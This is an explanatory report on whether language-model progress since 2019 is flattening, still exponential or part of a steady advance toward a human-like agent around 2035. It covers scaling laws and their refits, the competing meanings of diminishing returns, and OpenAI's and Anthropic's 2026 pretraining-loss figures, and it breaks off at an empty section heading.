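# Is Progress in Language Models Slowing or Still Exponential? The Scaling Trend since 2019 and the Forecast of a Human-like Agent around 2035

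## What the competing views claim

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. It can write an answer, a proof or another program by picking one token after another. Since 2019 these models have gone from staying on topic for a few paragraphs to solving open problems in mathematics, largely because developers used far more computing power on them. Some researchers and companies think the improvement is levelling off. Others think it is continuing exponentially, or that it is part of a steadier advance that began around 2012 and will lead to a human-like agent around 2035. A human-like agent here means an AI system that can learn and do most of the work a person can do at a computer, over long periods and without close supervision.

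### How developers make a language model

The core of a language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers in stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token at each point in a text, and the training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

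The standard measure of success is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when the model better predicts text it was not trained on. The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a token the model gave a 50 percent probability and 4.6 for one it gave 1 percent.

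A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question well. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, writes in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (last updated in October 2026) that raw prediction of internet text "regularly produces crazy outputs". Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. For the early chatbots, human raters scored the attempts. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on problems in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

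All of this takes compute, the arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Inference compute is the part a model uses while it answers, for instance on a longer chain of reasoning.

### Why accounts start in 2012 or in 2019

The main ideas behind neural networks date from the 1970s and 1980s, but for decades they gave modest results. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, now known as AlexNet, in a yearly contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They trained it on two graphics chips made for video games, which perform many simple multiplications at once. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right label for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, soon became the main method in the field.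 According to 80,000 Hours, the compute used for AI models has grown more than fourfold a year since the deep learning era began.

The scaling trend in this report begins in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. It kept nearly the same design as its predecessor but had more than ten times as many parameters and as much training text. Its prose stayed coherent for a couple of paragraphs, which observers at the time found remarkable. The assumption behind it mattered more for later work, namely that a developer could get a better model by increasing scale without changing the design. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, to its size, data and compute. Developers could use them to estimate in advance how much more accurate a larger model would be.

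*The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at roughly 4×10²¹, 3×10²³ and 2×10²⁵ operations, an increase of about 70 times from each model to the next. Over the same period, better methods, known as algorithmic progress, also cut the compute needed to reach a given result about threefold a year.

### Flattening, exponential growth or a steady advance

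The case that the trend since 2019 is flattening starts from those factors of 70. If each visible improvement takes that much more compute than the last, progress can continue only while developers can supply it, and text, chips, electricity and money are all finite. Newer techniques have made this less of a constraint, but their gains may be one-time. 80,000 Hours points out that reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and uses most of it now. From here, the compute spent on it can grow only as fast as the total. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, which isn't possible for much of the work people do.

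The most prominent recent statement along these lines comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University administers and for which an expert panel reports every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the twelve-person panel whose report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Its leading takeaway, which Smith (2026) reproduces in full in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling powered the chief advances of the past five years and "is running into data and compute constraints". The frontier is therefore shifting towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives the panel's reasons: developers are running out of fresh, good-quality data, and the compute behind the most advanced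 models has become too expensive. The panel expects further gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting those models reason for longer.

This is a narrower claim than Constantin's headline suggests. The panel holds that one approach is reaching its limits, which leaves room for AI to keep improving by other means. It also calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues. The fuller German version in idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat, in der Breite angekommen* (2026) adds that AI is cutting research times from years to months or weeks. Wooldridge's talk on the report also addressed why insiders in the field had earlier underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI100* (2026).

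Sara Hooker, a member of the panel, takes a harder line. Her paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms both Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B. The comparison with BLOOM is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with fewer parameters can still take more compute to train. Llama-3 8B was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, which took more compute than BLOOM's training did. The comparison with Falcon holds, since Falcon's training took several times as much compute as Llama's. It is evidence that better methods can matter more than scale alone, but a forecast of slower progress requires the gains from both to run out.

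Those who think progress is still exponential put more weight on what models can do than on how developers got there. They favour a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For coding, machine-learning engineering and cybersecurity, 80,000 Hours reports that the time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. They do not see the slower growth of pretraining as evidence of a slowdown, because developers turned to reinforcement learning when it offered a better return. The strongest version of this view adds a feedback loop in which each generation of models could speed up work on the next, because AI is best at mathematics and code, and AI research consists largely of both.

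The heads of the leading laboratories make similar claims. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Whether it will continue is the point in dispute. In June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, was "only a few years out", and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we are, like, in the singularity now". All three run companies that depend on investors sharing their optimism, and 80,000 Hours, which collects the statements, considers them too optimistic.

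The AI Index, a yearly survey, is a less partial source. Like AI100, it comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* summarises its finding as capability "accelerating, not plateauing", and cites SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, on which the best score rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 in a year. A score so close to the maximum is poor evidence of acceleration, but the rise does rule out a plateau during that year. The institute's two reports, issued within a single year, are consistent because AI100's finding that scaling is hitting constraints concerns the inputs to one method, while the AI Index's finding that capability is speeding up concerns results.

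Governments have mostly not endorsed any one view. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated by that year. Both take the current pace as given and describe how it might change.

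The steady-advance view begins earlier, with AlexNet in 2012. In its strongest form, it holds that progress between 2012 and 2019 came mainly from networks that recognised images, translated text and played board games. Pretraining on ever more text then drove progress for about five years, and since 2024 reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have produced much of it. On this view, AI kept advancing at a fairly even rate as the methods changed because the field kept gaining chips, money and researchers. Extending that trend leads to a human-like agent around 2035.

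80,000 Hours comes close to this position. It puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 percent and observes that new drivers of progress have appeared every couple of years. But it does not mainly expect steady progress from 2030 to 2035, because it thinks investment and the research workforce cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. AI would then either reach AGI by about 2030 or slow significantly. Forethought offers the position some indirect support. It argues that far more efficient methods must be possible, since humans learn from much less text than the internet contains, and that someone may find such a method and run it on existing data centres. That would cause a sudden jump rather than a steady advance.

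Whether progress appears to be slowing depends partly on the baseline. If pretraining on more text stopped improving models in 2027, an analyst measuring from 2019 would see the trend break, while one measuring from 2012 would see a change of method like the one around 2019 and look for the next. The flattening and steady-advance views are therefore compatible if only the current training method flattens, and language-model scaling could end without ruling out a human-like agent in 2035. The exponential view is harder to combine with that date. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working year takes about eight doublings, or less than three years at four months each. If that trend holds and carries over to work outside software, a forecast of 2035 is much too late.

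The long baseline also makes progress harder to measure. Compute gives a continuous series back to 2012, but compute is an input, and there is no obvious common scale for comparing the ability to sort photographs with the ability to write software. Without one, the claim that progress is steady rests partly on impressions, which differ. Forethought, for example, felt that progress was even faster during the years of rapid scaling than in the five years before them. Defenders of the view can also call any plateau a pause between methods, so the view needs a stated limit on how long a pause can last.

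### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Much of the argument between flattening and exponential growth turns on the phrase "diminishing returns", which people use for three separate things.

Diminishing returns, in the plainest sense, means that each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before. Every scaling law implies this. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) credits the 2020 laws with both formalising diminishing returns and making progress predictable. Forethought finds the same pattern in OpenAI's chart for o1, a reasoning model from 2024. The chart shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. Returns were already diminishing in this sense when GPT-3 and GPT-4 appeared, so the pattern cannot show that anything has changed since.

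The phrase can also mean that a model performs worse than the known power laws for scaling predict. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a two-line note on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, treats this as the real meaning of the claim. Such a shortfall would be significant, but outsiders need both the forecast and the measured loss to detect it, and companies seldom publish both.

When investors and economists say progress is slowing, they tend to mean that each dollar buys less useful capability. That depends on the model's loss, the price of chips and what customers will pay. Forethought judges that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most technical measures, but adds that financial returns could still grow quickly, since a modest gain in quality may make a model good enough for a job. The AI100 panel, in Constantin's account, finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic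 data or company returns, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". 80,000 Hours counters that frontier models bring in more than $100 billion in annualised revenue. Both statements can be true, because companies can have high revenue without making a profit.

A hypothetical case shows how these meanings get confused. A scaling law predicts that a tenfold increase in compute will lower a model's loss from 2.00 to 1.90, and that another tenfold increase will lower it to 1.81. A company trains both larger models and gets exactly those losses. A critic says returns are diminishing, because the second step took ten times as much compute as the first and lowered the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.10. An engineer at the company disagrees, because the loss matched the prediction. An investor sides with the critic, because customers will pay hardly anything extra for the new model. All three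 have their facts right, and further measurements of the loss would not settle their disagreement.

*Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, a blog essay, attributes much of the dispute to this kind of framing, in which pessimists call a trend diminishing returns and optimists call the same trend uneven progress that new techniques can extend. That explains the disagreement between the critic and the engineer, but not the dispute in general, because whether a model has missed its forecast is a question of fact. The AI100 panel's two reasons, scarce data and costly compute, do not answer that question. They affect how much longer developers can keep scaling, and a developer could run out of text or money even if every model performed as the scaling law predicted.

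## How prediction error falls as compute grows

In OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the loss of models that were small by today's standards, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of web text for training. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying an input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by 5 percent. When the researchers divided compute optimally between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered it by 11 percent. They saw no sign of the loss deviating from this trend at the largest scales they tried.

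A law of this form cannot hold forever, because it sends the loss towards zero and text is partly unpredictable. No model can know which name follows "my sister's name is". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into the formula. Their team at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would suffer. The second term is the extra loss that comes from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

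DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99, and most of the avoidable error comes from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same compute to train a model a quarter of the size, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94, and the model outperformed Gopher on most tests. They advised increasing size and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most new compute into size, partly because their training schedule made the error of runs on little data higher than necessary.

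As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users will train a small model for much longer than the rule suggests. Llama-3 8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A commercial model can therefore have a higher loss than its training compute could have achieved, and its developer may have accepted this to make the model cheaper to run.

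### What later refits changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their refit changed E to 1.82 and the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the published constants made the fit worse. The 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the fit were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that this hardly affected the results.

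The irreducible loss, E, is much less certain. The two fits nearly agree on Chinchilla's total loss, at 1.94 and 1.97, but the first puts the reducible part at 0.25 and the second at 0.16. *Skaling* (2026) explains that such estimates vary because the data constrain E only weakly, and the other constants shift to compensate for a wrong value. By estimating the other constants first and E afterwards, the paper reduced the formula's error on distant extrapolations from 2.46 to 0.79 percent on one set of runs and from 5.17 to 3.67 percent on another. On a loss of 1.94, an error of 2.46 percent is 0.048, about a fifth of the reducible loss that the 2022 fit assigns to Chinchilla.

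*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) goes further and recommends dropping the two-term formula, because it has little theoretical support and a small neural network fits the same data better. This criticism matters most for exact forecasts. In all the refits, error still falls slowly and regularly toward a floor, but nobody can tell from this pattern how much of the possible improvement is left.

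### What ten times the compute buys

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens uses compute C of roughly 6ND. For a given C, a larger model means fewer tokens. At the best split, shifting a little compute between parameters and tokens doesn't reduce the error, which implies that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both reducible terms then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154.

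Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the refitted exponents, ten times the compute cuts it by 34 percent, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

Compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and each fourfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by 0.81. The following table starts from a model with a reducible loss of 0.25, close to the 2022 figure for Chinchilla, and applies that growth for five years.

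| Year | Compute (start = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 1.940 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.202 | 1.892 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.163 | 1.853 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.132 | 1.822 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.107 | 1.797 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.086 | 1.776 |

Returns diminish in absolute terms: the first year lowers the loss by 0.048 and the fifth by only about 0.02, although the fifth adds 256 times as much compute. Proportional progress is steady, because each year removes the same 19 percent of the remaining avoidable error as long as compute keeps quadrupling annually. If compute only doubled each year, the yearly reduction would fall to 10 percent under the same law. Loss can therefore fall more slowly simply because compute is growing more slowly. Whether commercial models have followed such a curve has to be measured separately.

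### Is scaling a brute-force method?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a harsher view in the essay *The Scaling Paradox*, where he argues that logarithmic returns are characteristic of brute force. Computer scientists usually consider a problem intractable, at least by the method in use, when each equal step of progress multiplies the work required. For example, each extra digit on a combination lock makes it take ten times longer to try every combination. The scores of OpenAI's o1 followed the same logarithmic pattern.

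A power law is better than that in principle, but with a very small exponent the difference is hard to see. Ord treats accuracy as one divided by the loss, so with Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely call a method practical when the power is much above three. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that each halving of the error takes "a million times as much compute". According to Ord, better algorithms don't change this, since they reduce the compute needed for every result by some factor but leave the exponent the same.

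The estimate that halving the loss takes a million times more compute comes from a formula that leaves out irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute can remove. That makes it a poor guide to further progress. Barkeshli and colleagues find that this omission can make scaling exponents look less than half as large as they are. On Hoffmann's formula, which includes irreducible loss, halving the reducible part takes about 90 times the compute. The compute needed therefore still rises steeply, as roughly the sixth or seventh power of the factor by which reducible loss is cut. The same formula implies that no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss. Irreducible loss also bends the loss curve on logarithmic axes, even when the reducible part follows an exact power law, so the bend in DeepMind's published curve is not enough to show even worse scaling, as Ord suggests it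 does.

Another answer to Ord is that compute gets cheaper. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that returns are logarithmic and calculates the gains if spending stays flat. Better methods make compute about three times as effective each year, and better hardware adds a factor of 1.4, so the effective compute a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every 1.6 years. With the 2022 exponents, that would cut the reducible loss by about 20 percent a year. Better algorithms don't change the exponent, as Ord correctly notes, but a threefold gain each year compounds and can offset a cost that also grows exponentially.

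According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Most of the growth came from higher spending, since a dollar of hardware bought only about 1.3 times as much performance each year. The reply to Ord therefore depends on algorithmic progress keeping its pace, and Ord's argument is strongest if both algorithmic progress and budget growth slow. Ord also says that laboratories invested anyway because early models were so cheap that developers could multiply compute by thousands and still afford the result.

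A second reply is that the loss may not be the right measure of progress. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a string of random tokens to every text. This would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove, so every improvement would be a smaller percentage of the total, even though the models would be just as good as before. They suggest that the loss's distance from its floor is a more meaningful measure, and that a small decrease in that distance could bring a large gain in quality.

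Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide gains. If one token in a hundred decides whether a piece of reasoning succeeds, and a new model gives the right token a 50 percent probability at those points where the old one gave it 10 percent, that improvement lowers the average loss by only 0.016. By the formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by about 3 percent, but Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, an exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. One pair of models can't establish a general relation between loss and test scores, but it shows that scores can rise considerably while the loss curve looks nearly flat.

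### Why the law holds, and whether it must break

Loss can follow a power law even when the training data contain none. Barkeshli and colleagues found this by training small networks on random walks between points on a random graph. The result challenges the popular explanation that the power law comes from language itself. In language, a few words are very common and a great many are rare, and a model that learns patterns in order of frequency might inherit that shape. Ordinary statistics may be part of the reason, since even a program that learns probabilities by counting has an excess error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D. The data still seem to affect how steep the power law is, because the exponents changed step by step when the researchers moved from simplified text towards real language.

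In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) try to predict how steeply error falls with more data. They start from the observation that words influence later words more weakly as the distance between them grows. In a small sample of text, the links between distant words are too weak to distinguish from chance. More text makes them detectable, so the model can use a longer context to predict the next token. In their theory, the data exponent is γ/(2β), where γ is how fast the next token becomes more predictable with longer context and β is how fast the links weaken with distance (this β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula). If the links became half as strong each time the distance doubled, a hundred times as much text would make the useful context ten times as long.

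The researchers measured both quantities and predicted the exponent without fitting it to the loss curves. The prediction closely matched the results from models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. These models were small and limited only by the amount of data, so the theory has not yet been shown to apply to training at commercial scale. If it does, nothing in the theory would stop the error from falling as the law describes until it reaches the floor, as long as developers can find more text.

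Larger models may reach a lower loss partly because of how the loss changes within a training run. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that the loss falls quickly at first, and then its decline abruptly slows. They call this loss deceleration, and it is unrelated to any slowdown between generations of models. Early in training, most adjustments help with many examples at once. Later, an adjustment that improves some predictions tends to worsen others, and the gains largely cancel out. Larger models reach this point at a lower loss and improve faster after it. The slowdown came at a loss of 4.05 for a model with 14 million parameters and 2.64 for one with 7 billion. If the cancellation is the cause, a training method that reduced it could lower the loss without more scale. The researchers suggest this possibility but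 did not build such a method.

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their scaling trend would break down, because their recipe increased data so slowly that the loss forecast from compute would eventually fall below what the data allowed. They estimated that this would happen near 10²⁴ operations and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute, and guessed that models might have extracted all they could from text by then. GPT-4 later used about 2×10²⁵ operations, which is beyond that range. The contradiction came mostly from the recipe. If data grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, the two forecasts run almost parallel. The power law without a floor must still fail eventually. In the version with a floor, the loss can keep approaching that floor, E, but the formula assumes a supply of fresh text. Once the amount of data, D, stops growing, more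 compute can shrink only the term for model size.

### What the loss leaves out about abilities

The law predicts the average error over all kinds of text but not which abilities appear at which loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, where you can't tell from the smooth total which technologies produced it. The gains can also be uneven. Chinchilla had a higher average score than Gopher on MMLU but scored lower in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

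Researchers have to measure an ability directly to connect it to compute. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does this for programming. OpenAI had published how the share of correct programs rose with training compute on 23 fairly easy problems from the HumanEval test. Lohn converted the compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million. On the resulting curve, a $10 million model solves a problem 64 percent of the time and a $100 million model 74 percent. The curve reaches about 80 percent at a billion dollars and 91 percent at a trillion, but these figures extend it far beyond the data. Each tenfold increase in budget removes roughly a quarter of the remaining failures, much as such an increase removes a fixed share of the reducible loss.

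Lohn pointed out that the estimate was already out of date as a forecast of what programming models would achieve when it appeared. A system that used GPT-4 more cleverly had already scored 94.4 percent on HumanEval, a result that would have cost over a quadrillion dollars through scale alone. The gap between leading American and Chinese models on HumanEval narrowed from 31.6 points to 3.7 during 2024, according to an annual AI report quoted by R&D World, which suggests that high scores no longer required an exceptional developer. By 2026 the best models scored close to 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test, and nobody had paid for a trillion-dollar training run. The curve may still describe the effect of scale when everything else stays the same, but in practice developers changed their methods.

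Lohn also thought that growth in training compute was slowing. Overall compute capacity was still growing in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that tracks the resources behind AI, put the growth at 2.6-fold in a year. That figure covers more than the largest training runs.

A curve fitted to one ability may not carry over to others. Researchers have not found power laws for every skill, and some skills seem to appear suddenly. Lohn attributes many of these jumps to how the skills are scored. A model doing a long multiplication gets no credit unless every digit is right, so its score can stay near zero while its accuracy on single digits improves steadily.

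## Whether pretraining slowed in 2024 and sped up in 2026

Scaling laws come mostly from models that researchers trained to study scaling. Almost no loss figures for commercial models were public before November 2026, so people arguing over whether pretraining had stalled had to rely on press reports, prices and test scores.

### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

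OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model, and developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Users liked its prose and wide knowledge, but OpenAI's reasoning models easily beat it at competition mathematics. In July OpenAI withdrew the model from its API.

The press reports gave staff impressions and some test results, but not the loss or the compute. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether GPT-4.5 had missed the scaling law's forecast or had met it with an improvement too small for customers to pay for. OpenAI could tell, because its team tracked loss. In a talk summarised by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models, the GPT-4.5 team described pretraining as compression and preferred loss to benchmark scores as a measure of it.

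Outsiders could not tell from benchmarks whether pretraining had slowed in 2024, because the scores also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The scores themselves showed no slowdown. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that Epoch AI dates a faster trend in capability to early 2024, around the time people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

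### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposes loss as a shared measure that companies could use to pace their development, and writes that the urgent need for common safety standards outweighs the help these figures give competitors. The series runs from GPT-3.5 in 2022 through GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-5 models to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model.

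OpenAI measured every model on the same dataset, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training. The figures are for base models, after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. The table gives the values OpenAI stated, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss L into a probability, e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

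| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Lower range reached in 2026 | below 0.8 | above 45% |
| Model with major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are much lower than the 1.94 that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary web text. The irreducible loss must be lower too, but its value on this dataset is unknown.

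According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in its internal chat.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the models on the chart and finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score about the same. Improvement resumes with GPT-5.3, in February 2026, and the drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is large. If GPT-5.2 was still near 0.91, OpenAI's loss fell by more than 0.11 in under a year, after hardly changing for almost three years.

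Part of the flat stretch reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell. GPT-4.5 reached GPT-5.5's level of loss in early 2025, a year before the loss curve turned down, so OpenAI could already train a model that predicted its code better than GPT-4 did. OpenAI then went back to models with a higher loss, presumably because GPT-4.5 cost too much to run.

A developer can also use better methods to make a model cheaper instead of lowering its loss, and the loss curve doesn't show that kind of progress. When GPT-4o appeared in 2024, OpenAI charged a sixth of GPT-4's original price for input tokens and a quarter for output tokens. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, but these cuts suggest that OpenAI used much of its progress to make models cheaper.

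### How METR fitted two lines

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

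When the two lines meet at the break, a fit of this kind has the form

L(t) = a − b₁t before the break, and L(t) = a − b₁τ − b₂(t − τ) after it,

where t is time in years, a is the starting level, b₁ and b₂ are the two rates of decline and τ is the date of the break. For any given τ, a computer finds the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the points and the lines. It repeats this for every possible τ and keeps the best.

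The two-line fit has four adjustable numbers for about a dozen points, and only the few models released since February determine the second slope. Adding a second line can only improve the fit, even if the points only scatter around one straight trend. Choosing the break date to suit the data improves the fit further, so an ordinary significance test, which assumes the date was fixed beforehand, would overstate the evidence for a break. The points also may not be independent, since a company can release several models built on one pretraining run.

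Release dates add further error, because the delay between the end of pretraining and release varies. At 0.156 a year, the loss falls by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November 2026. If the pretraining runs behind that drop were spread over eleven months instead, the rate would be about 0.13 a year, or 0.20 if they were spread over seven.

So few points could also fit a single drop in loss, when OpenAI solved a particular problem, followed by a slower decline, instead of a change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) tried this kind of fit on a different METR dataset, which tracks the capability of Anthropic's models. A jump at one model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched those points quite well. On OpenAI's losses, such a fit would attribute part of the 2026 drop to the jump and give a slower rate afterward.

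These problems don't cast doubt on the drop itself, since a fall of more than 0.11 in under a year is hard to mistake for scatter after such a long flat stretch. But they do make the factor of seven unreliable, and so does the choice of starting point. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR's first line covers more than three years and falls by only 0.07 to 0.09 in total, depending on the date in 2022 assigned to GPT-3.5. Nearly all of that decline had therefore happened by GPT-4's release in March 2023. If METR had started from GPT-4, the first slope would have been close to zero and the ratio far above seven.

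In 2026 OpenAI seems to have returned to its pace of 2022. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took between four months and a year, depending on how one dates GPT-3.5, so the rate was between 0.08 and 0.24 a year. The 2026 rate of 0.156 is in the middle of that range, though two models cannot establish a trend.

Forecasts depend heavily on which rate of improvement continues. The loss would fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months at the recent rate, but would take about three years at the earlier rate.

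### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, in a piece by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) sets the curve beside OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both. Kaplan calls loss a good research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

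The two companies' values are not directly comparable because the companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. A model that divides the document into 1,300 tokens has a loss of 0.92 per token, and one that divides it into 1,700 has a loss of 0.71. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference if both companies used the same documents.

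The timing of changes is easier to compare, and capability gains sped up at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. A change in one company's rate can therefore come from that company's own history.

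### What caused the fall in 2026

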